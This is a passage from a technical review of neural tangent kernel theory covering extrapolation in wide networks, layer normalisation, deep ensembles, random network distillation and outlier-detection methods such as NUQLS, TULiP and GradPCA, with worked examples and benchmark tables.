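Ziomek and colleagues give a different bound, n√(C·max|y|/λ_min), which is wrong for large labels. It grows as the square root of the largest label, but the average output is proportional to the labels. At a training input, the output equals the label, so a large enough label exceeds the bound. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that a finite bound exists.

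The bound can be loose. For the earlier two-point kernel matrix [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] with labels 1 and 0, C = 1 and λ_min = 0.1, so the bound allows outputs of up to 4.5. Using YᵀH⁻¹Y directly lowers this to 2.3. As a training set grows, more of its inputs resemble one another and λ_min tends to fall, which raises the bound. The bound covers only the average over random starts. A single network's output also includes its seed part, and the normalisation keeps the spread of that part finite too.

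### Why the guarantee depends on training

Ziomek and colleagues prove that, even with layer normalisation, some parameter settings that minimise the training loss give arbitrarily large outputs.

If a network has more neurons in its last hidden layer than there are training examples, its output weights can be changed in a direction at right angles to the activation vectors of all the training inputs. Such a change doesn't affect any training output, and so doesn't affect the loss. It does alter the output at most other inputs, in proportion to the size of the change, which can be as large as we like. So although each of these networks has bounded outputs, no single bound covers them all.

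Gradient descent in the kernel regime avoids these solutions because it converges to the parameters closest to their initial values that still fit the data. The guarantee therefore depends on both the architecture and the training method, and it may not hold for a network whose training leaves the kernel regime.

### Tests of layer normalisation on finite networks

Ziomek and colleagues used ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, far from infinite width. They first trained the networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola in one dimension, with five random starts each. Networks without normalisation continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with normalisation soon levelled off. The position of the normalisation made little difference. At the start of training, the empirical NTK for inputs between −25 and 25 was also orders of magnitude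 larger in the network without normalisation than in those with it.

The second test used 45,730 proteins, and the task was to predict a measure of the distances between atoms from nine physical and chemical features. The networks trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and then made predictions for larger ones. On proteins in the training range, every method had an R² between 0.58 and 0.61. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation had an R² of 0.50, wherever it was placed. Networks without it had an R² of 0.31, and XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had 0.27. The networks without layer normalisation made more extreme predictions, and their errors grew fastest with surface area.

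In the third test, networks estimated people's ages from photographs. A fixed, pretrained network turned each image into features, and only the layers after it were trained. The training images came from four of the dataset's five ethnicity labels, and the test images from the fifth, "Others". Over 250 random starts, R² on the new group was 0.47 with normalisation before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with normalisation before both hidden layers. Normalising only before the second layer did worse, but clearly better than no normalisation.

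The protein result tests the theory more directly than the face result, because larger proteins have larger values of an input feature. There is no evidence that faces from an unseen group produce longer feature vectors, so layer normalisation may help there for another reason. Bounded outputs are not always better. On the straight line, the plain network continued the correct trend but the normalised ones did not. Ziomek and colleagues say they do not claim to have solved extrapolation.

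### Drift towards a constant

Experiments on images and text seem to contradict the theory of linear growth. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the training loss if used for every input. For squared loss this is the average label, and for cross-entropy it is the frequency of each class.

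The experiments covered convolutional networks and a Transformer on eight datasets, with three loss functions and five training runs each. The shifts between training and test data included added noise, drawings and sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews from a different source. To measure how unusual each test set was, a small classifier was trained to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' outputs were to the constant.

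The third loss function trains the network to predict a mean and a variance for each label. On unusual inputs, the predicted variance rose towards the high value that is best when the input is unknown. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the outputs shrink towards zero.

Measurements inside the networks suggest a different mechanism. In the later layers, the activations of unusual inputs lay more in directions that the next weight matrix maps nearly to zero, so the signal from the input shrank from layer to layer while the biases remained. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output from the biases alone closely matched the optimal constant.

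Their theory supports only part of this account. For deep ReLU networks trained to separate two classes with an exponential loss, it shows that training favours weight matrices close to rank one, which pass on little except the component of their input along a single direction. Inputs whose activations have little component along that direction give small outputs. The measurements support the hypothesis that unusual inputs behave this way, but the theory does not prove it. If the last layer has a bias, the theory shows that this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the optimal constant only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

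A designer can use this drift to make a system cautious by choosing a suitable loss. Kang and colleagues gave networks a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. On unusual images, the predictions of networks trained to predict the rewards drifted towards −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so these networks abstained more often. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label in their training data, and they received much less reward as the shift grew.

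### Longer inputs and unfamiliar directions

The two sets of findings concern different ways of moving away from the training data. Xu and colleagues increase the length of the input vector but keep its direction. Noise, rotation or a new drawing style mostly changes an image's direction, while pixel values stay within their usual range. The theory of Kang and colleagues likewise limits inputs to length one, so only their direction can vary.

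For squared loss, the kernel itself predicts a drift to the average label when only the direction changes. Suppose that all inputs have length one and that the n training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, as random vectors in high dimension are. The bias-free two-layer ReLU kernel is then 2 on the diagonal of H and 1/π elsewhere. A new input at right angles to all of them has the kernel value 1/π with each. The matrix H multiplies the vector (1, …, 1) by 2 + (n − 1)/π, so the data part is

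(1/π) Σ yᵢ / (2 + (n − 1)/π) = ȳ · n/(n + 2π − 1),

where ȳ is the average label. With 100 examples, every such input gets an average prediction of 0.95ȳ. If the training inputs resemble one another, their kernel values are larger and the constant is closer to zero. At an average kernel value of 0.64, it is about half of ȳ. Ziomek and colleagues make a related suggestion, that in very high dimension the kernel is almost constant until inputs become large.

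This calculation shows that drift does not require feature learning, but it does not fully explain the networks that Kang and colleagues trained, which did learn features. Even in the kernel regime, the seed part would add random variation around the constant to any single network's output.

If the input also becomes longer, the effect depends on the architecture. Without biases or normalisation, an input ten times as long gets ten times the output, so a prediction of 0.95ȳ becomes 9.5ȳ. Layer normalisation removes most of this effect. In a classifier without it, the larger output makes the prediction more confident. An output of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.62, and an output of 5 to 0.993. Such a classifier can therefore become less certain on a noisy photograph but almost completely certain on one whose pixel values are far outside the normal range.

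Drift is a tendency across whole datasets, and individual inputs may not follow it. Kang and colleagues found that it fails for adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to change the prediction. They do not yet know which properties of a shift determine when drift can be relied on.

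## Why does disagreement between trained networks reveal outliers?

When several wide networks with the same architecture train on the same data from different random starts, they share the data part of the end-point formula. They differ only in their seed parts, the remainders of their random initial functions. Every seed part is zero at the training inputs, so the networks agree there. At an input where the training data barely constrain the output, each network keeps much of its own initial output, so the outputs vary widely. A wide spread therefore indicates that the input is unlike the training data.

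### Deep ensembles

A group of networks trained in this way is called a deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed it as a way to measure uncertainty with less computation than Bayesian methods. The method uses five networks by default, each trained on the whole dataset with its own random initial weights and order of examples. In the paper's experiments, results were worse when each network instead trained on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

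For numerical targets, each of their networks outputs a mean and a variance. The total variance of the ensemble is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. The first term estimates the noise in the labels, and the second measures disagreement between the networks, which is the only part the kernel theory covers. In a test on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, this total was a better measure of uncertainty than the spread between networks trained on plain squared loss. This is expected, because networks that exactly fit the same training data agree at the training inputs, however noisy the labels are.

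### The variance over random starts

Let q = Θ(x, X)H⁻¹ be the row of n weights that the end-point formula gives to the training inputs when it predicts at x. The seed part is then f_0(x) − q f_0(X). Its average over random starts is zero, so its variance is the average of its square. The initial outputs have covariance κ, and multiplying out the square gives

V(x) = κ(x, x) − 2 q κ(X, x) + q κ(X, X) qᵀ,

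where qᵀ is q written as a column. Lee and colleagues derived this formula. Its three terms have separate meanings:

- κ(x, x) is the variance of the output at x before training.
- −2 q κ(X, x) comes from the correlation between the initial output at x and the initial outputs at the training inputs. When training removes the initial outputs at the training inputs, it usually removes part of the one at x too.
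- q κ(X, X) qᵀ is the variance of the correction itself. Each network starts with different random outputs at the training inputs, so training moves the output at x by a different amount in each.

At a training input xᵢ, the weight on xᵢ is 1 and all other weights are 0, so V = κ − 2κ + κ = 0. If all the kernel values between x and the training inputs are zero, the weights are zero too and the variance stays at κ(x, x).

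In the three-bit example, a bias-free two-layer ReLU network trains on the four strings whose third bit is +1, and x is the unseen string (1, 1, −1). The table gives the kernel values between x and the training strings, and the resulting weights.

| Training string | Θ with x | κ with x | Weight q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.7056 | 0.5028 | 0.4866 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.0389 | 0.1695 | −0.1932 |
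| (−1, 1, 1) | 0.0389 | 0.1695 | −0.1932 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.1269 |

The three terms of the variance are 1, −0.358 and 0.123, so V = 0.76. By symmetry, the other three unseen strings have the same variance. Training on half the cube reduces the variance from 1 to 0 on the seen strings but only to 0.76 on the unseen ones.

The gap in variance between seen and unseen strings opens early in training. Lee and colleagues also give the variance at time t, which has the same form with q(I − e^(−tH)) in place of q, where I is the identity matrix. At t = 1, with the loss summed over the four strings, the variance has already fallen to 0.02 on the seen strings, while it is 0.79 on the unseen ones. The remaining variance on the seen strings lies mostly along x₁x₂, the pattern with the smallest eigenvalue of H.

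### Why the variance is not a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over functions, and conditions it on the labels to obtain a posterior. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian process, which means that the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. If its mean is zero, its covariance is K and the labels contain no noise, the posterior at x has

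mean K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹Y and variance K(x, x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹K(X, x).

A wide network is a draw from a Gaussian process with covariance κ before training, but training corrects it with weights computed from Θ. If κ is a multiple of Θ, say κ = cΘ, the last two terms of V are −2 and +1 times the same quantity. They combine to give

V(x) = c [Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)H⁻¹Θ(X, x)],

which is the posterior variance for a prior with covariance cΘ. Lee and colleagues point out that this happens when the activation function is the identity and the network has no biases. It also happens if only the output layer trains, because κ then replaces Θ in the weights.

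For an ordinary ReLU network the two kernels are not proportional, and the ensemble's variance isn't a posterior variance. The weights κ(x, X)κ(X, X)⁻¹ reconstruct f_0(x) from f_0(X) with the least remaining variance, which is the posterior variance for the prior κ. Gradient descent uses the weights q instead, so the ensemble's variance is at least as large.

The variance can even rise above its value before training. For example, consider a two-layer ReLU network trained on a single input, and a new input at cosine −½ to it, both of length one. Between these inputs, Θ is −0.058 and κ is 0.109. The weight is −0.029, and the variance rises from 1 to 1.007. This increase is tiny, but conditioning a Gaussian process on data can never increase its variance.

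*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also separates the two kinds of variance, but says that in practice one can treat the spread of trained networks as a measure of confidence.

### Adding a random function to make the kernels match

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, turn the ensemble into a Bayesian one by supplying the missing variance. A random network starts with covariance κ, which is only the output layer's share of the NTK, so it lacks the lower layers' share, Θ − κ. Their procedure for each network is:

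1. Draw the initial parameters θ₀ as usual.
2. Draw a second, independent set of initial parameters and set its output-layer entries to zero. Call the result θ*.
3. Define the fixed function δ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·θ*.
4. Train the sum f + δ on the labels by changing only the parameters of f, and use the same sum for predictions.

The function δ is a sum of lower-layer gradients with independent standard normal weights, so its covariance is the inner product of those gradients, which is Θ − κ in the infinite-width limit. In that limit δ is also independent of f_0, so f_0 + δ starts with covariance Θ. Since δ never changes, it doesn't affect the gradients, and the kernel that governs training is still Θ. The initial covariance now matches the training kernel, so the trained network is an exact sample from the posterior whose prior has covariance Θ.

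Standard software can compute the extra function efficiently because its value at x is a single product of the network's gradient with a fixed vector.

In the three-bit example, the variance before training is now Θ(x, x) = 2. On the unseen string (1, 1, −1), training reduces it by

0.4866 × 0.7056 − 2 × 0.1932 × 0.0389 + 0.1269 × 0 = 0.328,

so the variance after training is 2 − 0.328 = 1.67. On the seen strings it is 0. The table compares three ensembles on these data.

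| Ensemble | Variance before training | After, on seen strings | After, on unseen strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the output layer trains | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| All layers train | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| All layers train, with δ added | 2 | 0 | 1.67 |

He and colleagues prove that the variances always come in this order. The first inequality follows from the argument about the best weights. The second holds because δ has a seed part independent of the network's, whose variance (0.91 here) adds to the total. Adding δ does not change the average prediction. Bayesian ensembles are therefore more cautious than ordinary ones in the infinite-width limit. But He and colleagues say there is no general way to tell when the extra caution helps, since no prior fits a real problem exactly.

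For noisy labels, He and colleagues add fresh random noise to each network's copy of the labels and penalise changes in the parameters from their starting values. Their method builds on *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which fits an adjustable function on top of a fixed random one and gives exact posterior samples for linear models. They point out that the earlier method ignores the difference between κ and Θ.

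They checked the theory on finite networks with a one-dimensional task, y = x sin(x) plus a little noise, and 20 training points in two clusters. The networks had two hidden layers of 512 neurons and erf activations, for which both kernels have closed forms. With δ, the ensemble's mean and variance matched those of the exact posterior. Without it, the mean was similar but the variance was smaller, and the ensemble was overconfident away from the two clusters. The test is small, but it shows that a width of 512 can be enough for the formulas for both the mean and the variance to hold.

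### Random network distillation

An ensemble requires several trained networks. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, obtain a novelty score from one trained network and one untrained one. The method, random network distillation (RND), works as follows:

1. Create a target network g with random weights and never train it.
2. Create a predictor network u with random weights of its own.
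3. Train u by gradient descent to lower the squared difference between u(x) and g(x) on the inputs collected so far.
4. Score a new input by its copying error, the squared difference between u(x) and g(x).

The method needs no labels. Burda and colleagues designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In some video games, the program may play for a very long time without finding a reward, so they add the copying error to the reward to encourage the program to visit new situations.

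They first tested the idea on MNIST. They trained the predictor on a fixed number of images, mixing zeros and one other digit in varying proportions. Its copying error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

Prediction errors can be large for four reasons: there were few similar training examples, the target is random, the predictor is too limited to represent the target, or training failed to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates novelty. Random targets are a serious problem for programs rewarded for errors in predicting what they will observe next, because such programs would watch television static indefinitely. Random network distillation (RND) removes the second and third causes because its target is a fixed function that a suitable predictor can represent, but training can still fail to find the best predictor.

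The inputs also need scaling because a frozen target cannot adapt to them. Burda and colleagues subtract the running average of each input coordinate, divide by its standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. Without such scaling, the target's outputs may hardly vary between inputs and so carry little information about them.

The score would be useless if the predictor learned exactly the target's weights, because it would then copy the target perfectly everywhere. Burda and colleagues report that standard gradient descent did not find such a solution on MNIST. In the kernel regime, theory also predicts this, because gradient descent converges to the fit nearest to the predictor's starting weights, not to the target's.

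### Why the copying error measures ensemble variance

Burda and colleagues suggested, by analogy with Bayesian linear regression, that the copying error is a kind of uncertainty. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the connection exact for infinitely wide networks.

The predictor trains on the labels g(X), so by the end-point formula it finishes at

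u_∞(x) = u_0(x) + q (g(X) − u_0(X)).

Subtracting g(x) gives the copying error before squaring:

u_∞(x) − g(x) = [u_0(x) − q u_0(X)] − [g(x) − q g(X)].

Both brackets have the form of a seed part, one built from the predictor's initial function and the other from the target. The difference between two members of a deep ensemble is also a difference between two seed parts, because the data part cancels. So if the predictor and target have the same architecture, the copying error has exactly the same distribution as the disagreement between two ensemble members, even though the target never trains.

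The two brackets are independent and each has variance V(x), so their difference has variance 2V(x). Hence

½ E[(u_∞(x) − g(x))²] = V(x).

(Zanger and colleagues omit the factor ½ in the corollary that states this result, but include it in their proof and later theorem.) On the unseen strings of the three-bit example, the expected squared copying error is 1.53 and the ensemble variance is half that. If the target has a different architecture, its own initial covariance replaces κ in the second bracket, and the score generally no longer equals the ensemble variance.

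The equality holds for the average over many random pairs of networks, and a single pair with one output estimates that average poorly. The copying error is normally distributed around zero, so even at an unfamiliar input, its square is less than a tenth of the average about a quarter of the time.

In practice, RND avoids this problem by giving both networks many outputs, or heads, that share the same hidden layers. Zanger and colleagues use the fact that in the infinite-width limit the heads are statistically independent. Each head has its own random output weights, and the NTK between different heads is zero, so training one head doesn't affect another. With K heads, half the average squared error is distributed as

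(V(x)/K) × χ²_K,

where χ²_K is the sum of the squares of K independent standard normal numbers. The sample variance of K + 1 separately trained networks has the same distribution. One predictor with K heads thus provides as much information about V(x) as an ensemble of K + 1 networks.

Variance estimates from small ensembles are noisy. With K networks, the relative standard deviation of the estimate is √(2/(K−1)), which is 71% for five networks and 6% for 512 heads. For about one unfamiliar input in four, five networks give an estimate below half the true variance.

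### Exact posterior samples

Zanger and colleagues also build a Bayesian version of RND, with the same idea that He and colleagues used for ensembles. They replace the target by

g̃(x) = ∇u(x; ϑ₀)·ψ*,

where ϑ₀ holds the predictor's starting parameters and ψ* is an independent set of initial parameters whose output-layer entries are zero. This target has covariance Θ − κ and the predictor starts with covariance κ, so their difference starts with covariance Θ. After training, the copying error has mean zero and variance

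Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)H⁻¹Θ(X, x).

This is the posterior variance for the prior Θ, this time without a factor of ½. In the three-bit example, it is 1.67 on the unseen strings.

Adding the unsquared error of one head to the posterior mean, Θ(x, X)H⁻¹Y, gives a posterior sample, so the K heads give K independent samples. The mean comes from a separate network trained on the labels. One such network is enough if it is infinitely wide and its initial output is subtracted throughout training. If the labels in the three-bit example are x₁, the samples at (1, 1, −1) have mean 0.36 and standard deviation 1.29, so about 39% of them are negative.

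The samples are exact only in the infinite-width limit, and only if training runs by gradient flow to convergence on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning the data change as the program explores, and Zanger and colleagues leave that case open. The independence argument also fails for finite networks that learn features, because heads that share hidden layers then influence one another.

### A numerical test of the equivalence

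Zanger and colleagues compared the variance of the predictions of 512 separately trained networks with the copying errors of a single RND model with 512 heads. The networks had two layers and used SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as their activation function. They trained on 10 points drawn from a standard normal distribution in three dimensions, and were evaluated on 5,000 more points from the same distribution. The separately trained networks' target was x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃.

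The average squared gap between the two scores fell sharply as the networks got wider, and the trend was already visible at widths used in practice. At individual test points, the scores became more closely correlated and their scales came to match. The Bayesian versions behaved the same way. A small gap should remain at any width, because two independent estimates from about 512 samples each typically differ by 9%.

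This confirms the algebra and shows that the limit is a useful guide for small problems, but it provides little evidence about large ones. The inputs had only three dimensions, the test points came from the training distribution, and training used all the data at every step, whereas practical RND uses small random batches.

### The labels, and what finite width changes

V(x) does not depend on the labels Y. In the infinite-width limit, an ensemble trained on random labels therefore has the same spread at each input as one trained on the correct labels. The spread depends on the architecture and on where the training inputs are, not on what the networks learned about them.

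At finite width this is only approximately true. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyse linearised networks in which each random start gives a slightly different kernel. The weights q then vary from network to network, and so does the data part. To leading order, the variance has four components:

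- the variance formula above, with kernels averaged over random starts;
- the variance of the data part, caused by noise in the kernel multiplying the labels;
- a similar component, in which the kernel noise multiplies the initial outputs;
- a correlation term.

The last three shrink in proportion to one over the width. The second grows in proportion to the square of the labels, and it remains even when every network starts with an output of zero.

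In a two-dimensional example with labels of 1 and −1, the first component increased with distance from the training points, while the second depended on the angle between an input and the training points. Ensembles of 100 linearised networks on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the predicted dependence on width, even for deeper networks that the proof does not cover. For fully trained networks with one hidden layer, Kobayashi and colleagues show that the error of the linear approximation does not obscure the components. Their argument assumes that training changes the kernel by an amount of order one over the width. Experiments support this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

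### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

The expected squared error of a single wide network at an input with correct value y is

(μ(x) − y)² + V(x),

where μ(x) is the data part. A large variance therefore guarantees a large expected error for a single network, although the average of many networks may still be accurate. A small variance guarantees nothing, because the first term can have any size.

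Suppose the labels in the three-bit example are x₁x₂. The data part on the four unseen strings is also x₁x₂, which is correct if the true target does not depend on the third bit. If the true target is instead x₁x₂x₃, which gives the same training labels, the data part has the wrong sign on all four strings, with a squared error of 4 on each. The variance is 0.76 in both cases.

The variance is low wherever the kernel ties the output at x closely to the outputs at the training inputs. For example, with one training input and a new input at cosine 0.99 to it, the variance across two-layer ReLU networks is 0.02. So if a small change to an image alters its correct label, the networks will all tend to make the same mistake. Networks can also agree far from the training data. If a training input is multiplied by ten, every ReLU network that has no biases and fits the data outputs ten times the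 label, so the variance is zero.

In an extreme case, the bias-free two-layer network trains on seven of the eight three-bit strings, with the parity x₁x₂x₃ as the label. The network's eight outputs, each multiplied by this parity, must add up to zero, so every network that fits the seven labels outputs −7 times the correct value on the unseen string. The ensemble variance there is therefore zero. Random network distillation also gives a copying error of zero on that string, because the predictor and target networks satisfy the same constraint.

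The overall size of the score also depends on the scale of the networks' initial functions, a choice unrelated to the data. Subtracting half of each network's initial output cuts the variance to a quarter at every input and leaves the average prediction unchanged. The variance can therefore rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are to a given architecture, but its size is a meaningful error estimate only if the initial functions vary on a scale that suits the labels. He et al. encountered this problem in classification, where they multiplied the class labels by an adjustable factor to match the scale of the NTK. The factor was an important setting that could trade performance on familiar inputs against performance on unfamiliar ones.

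## How well do these outlier detectors work in practice?

To test a detector, researchers mix familiar inputs, drawn from the same source as the training data, with outliers from a different dataset. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random familiar input. Guessing gives 50%. A second measure, FPR95, is the share of outliers accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Results vary a lot with the network, the training data and the choice of outliers, and no detector is best in every test.

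### Removing one source of disagreement at a time

Members of a finite-width ensemble disagree partly because their initial functions differ and partly because their initial kernels differ. Kobayashi and colleagues built ensembles with only one of these differences:

- To leave only kernel noise, they subtract each network's initial output, so that every member starts at zero.
- To leave only function noise, they start every member from the same weights and subtract the shared initial output. They then add the output of a second random network, which never trains and is different for each member.

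The table gives the AUROC of ensembles trained on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets.

| Training data | Outliers | Standard ensemble | Kernel noise only | Function noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 97.4% | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 93.0% | 87.3% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 88.4% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 55.7% | 55.4% | 45.5% |

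On MNIST, removing the kernel noise from the standard ensemble improved detection, while removing the function noise made it worse. On CIFAR-10, removing either source made detection worse. House numbers were almost undetectable as outliers to CIFAR-10, and the ensemble with only function noise tended to score them as more familiar than CIFAR-10's test images.

Linear theory predicted these effects well on small datasets. With 1,000 training images, each of the three ensembles had an AUROC within about two points of its linearised version's on every outlier set shown for both image datasets.

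The pattern changed for ensembles of eight wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble with only kernel noise had the advantage on most outlier sets. The evidence is fairly weak, since Kobayashi and colleagues highlighted any improvement with a p-value below 0.2. On CIFAR-100, whose images closely resemble those of CIFAR-10, subtracting the initial output made almost no difference (83.1% against 83.0% with cross-entropy loss). Kobayashi and colleagues do not claim that their theory holds for these networks, so a user has to find out by experiment which source of noise to remove.

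### An ensemble of linearised networks

Training many networks is expensive. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, propose a cheaper ensemble built around one trained network. Their method, NUQLS, has four steps:

1. Train a network as usual and call its final weights θ̂.
2. Replace the network by its linear approximation around θ̂.
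3. Make several copies of this linear model. Start each from θ̂ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation γ, and train it on the original data.
4. Use the average output as the prediction and the variance between copies as the uncertainty.

Training removes the part of the noise that changes the outputs on the training data and leaves the rest. For squared loss, if the gradients at the training inputs are linearly independent, the variance is

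γ² [Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x)],

where Θ is the empirical NTK at θ̂. This is the formula for the Bayesian ensembles described earlier, multiplied by γ², but the kernel has already adapted to the labels. The proof does not cover cross-entropy loss, although the image experiments use classifiers.

Those experiments trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with five random starts. The outlier score was the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when every class gets the same probability.

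| Method | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, FashionMNIST | Time in seconds, MNIST | Time in seconds, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.8% | 84.0% | 257 | 158 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.2% | 87.6% | 2,845 | 1,587 |
| NUQLS | 93.0% | 90.4% | 106 | 89 |

NUQLS matched the deep ensemble on MNIST, where NUQLS's results varied by 2.6 points between runs, and beat it on FashionMNIST. The times for NUQLS must leave out training the original network, which takes longer than running NUQLS. With that training included, NUQLS is still about eight times faster than the deep ensemble on MNIST and six times faster on FashionMNIST. Its predictions were slightly less accurate than the deep ensemble's on both datasets (89.1% against 89.6% on FashionMNIST).

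The main gap in this evidence is that Wilson and colleagues compare NUQLS only with other Bayesian-style methods. They leave out scores computed from a network's internal features, which they acknowledge generally detect outliers very well.

### Perturbing the trained weights

*TULiP* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining. It considers what would happen if the network's function were changed slightly before the end of training and training then continued. If training is linear and the kernel is constant, the paper bounds how far the final output at a new input z would move. The bound grows with the distance between the gradient vector at z and the nearest gradient vector of a training input.

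Finding that distance requires the training data, so the practical method uses a looser bound that needs only the trained weights:

1. Add small random noise to all the weights, ten times over, and record the outputs at z. The average squared change is proportional to Θ(z, z).
2. Move the weights a little further in the direction in which training moved them, and record how much the output at z changes. A large change suggests that training had a lot to do with this input. (The real initial weights are usually unknown, so the method uses their average, which is mostly zero.)
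3. Add a constant to the result of step 1 and subtract a multiple of the result of step 2. This estimates the squared bound.
4. Rescale the ten noisy outputs around the original one so that their variance matches the estimate.
5. Convert the ten outputs to probabilities, average them, and use the entropy of the average as the outlier score.

This takes 12 forward passes per input and no gradient computation. It also needs a small validation set to calibrate the constants.

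The second step is essential. On ImageNet, Θ(z, z) alone was only slightly better than guessing, and adding the second step raised the AUROC for very different images by more than 15%. The theory assumes that z is close to the training data as measured by the kernel, which an outlier might be expected to violate. Zhang and colleagues checked this condition on ImageNet and found that even images very unlike the training data satisfied it, so the condition is evidently weak.

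TULiP was tested on OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark that separates near outliers, which resemble the training images, from far ones. Each entry in the table gives the AUROC for near and then far outliers, in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the plain prediction | 88.1 / 90.8 | 80.6 / 78.1 | 83.6 / 90.5 | 76.6 / 86.2 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
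| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| TULiP | 89.4 / 92.3 | 80.8 / 78.8 | 83.8 / 91.1 | 78.4 / 88.9 |

A logit is a classifier's raw output for one class, before conversion to probabilities. ViM measures how much of an input's activation vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. ASH deletes many of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

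TULiP improved on plain entropy in every column, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. For near outliers, it had the highest AUROC of all the methods tested on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-100 it ranked fourth in Zhang and colleagues' own results, although they claim a top-two place on all four. The methods ahead of it included the largest logit, which takes a single forward pass to compute.

TULiP is less competitive on far outliers. On ImageNet-1K it scored slightly below the largest logit and seven points below ASH. But ASH did much worse when Zhang and colleagues switched to weights from a newer training recipe for the same architecture. It fell to 36.0% on near outliers and 29.9% on far ones, well below guessing. TULiP fell to 66.8% and 74.4%, and the largest logit beat both methods with 69.2% and 76.5%.

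### Comparing gradients with class averages

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient vectors themselves. It relies on NTK alignment, a change in the empirical NTK that usually accompanies successful training of a classifier. Kernel values between images of the same class become large, and those between images of different classes become small. The gradients of familiar images then lie close to a space with about one dimension per class. Alignment is a form of feature learning, so GradPCA depends on the kernel changing during training, which infinite-width theory rules out.

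For a classifier with C classes, the method works as follows:

1. Combine the logits into one number, for example by taking the largest.
2. For each class, average the gradient of this number over the training images. By default, use only the parameters of the last hidden layer.
3. Subtract the overall average from the C class averages and find their principal components. Keep enough components to account for 99% of the variance.
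4. For a new input, compute the gradient, subtract the overall average, and find the fraction of its length that lies in the space of these components.
5. If the fraction is below a threshold, report an outlier.

The third step takes little computation because it needs only the eigenvectors of a C × C matrix, however many parameters the network has. The method needs labelled training data and stores up to C gradient vectors. It processed more than 100 ImageNet images per second, and on the CIFAR datasets it was about as fast as scores based on the logits.

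Seleznova and colleagues prove a one-sided guarantee for detectors of this kind. Suppose that the covariance of familiar gradients has rank C, with smallest nonzero eigenvalue λ, and that the estimated covariance is off by at most ε. An input is then certainly outside the training distribution if the fraction of its squared gradient length inside the estimated space is below

1 − 2ε/(λ − ε).

If ε is a tenth of λ, the threshold is 0.78. We can't conclude anything about inputs above the threshold. If outliers have gradients in the same space as familiar inputs, the method cannot detect them.

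The experiments compared networks pretrained on a larger image collection with networks trained only on the dataset in question. The table gives the AUROC averaged over several sets of outliers.

| Score | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 82.1% | 61.7% | 71.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.7% | 74.7% | 43.6% |
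| DICE | 93.2% | 70.6% | 91.7% |
| Kernel PCA on activations | 95.4% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| GradPCA | 94.0% | 82.1% | 90.2% |

Mahalanobis distance compares an input's activations with the average for each class. DICE ignores the less important weights when computing the logits. Kernel PCA resembles GradPCA but uses activations instead of gradients.

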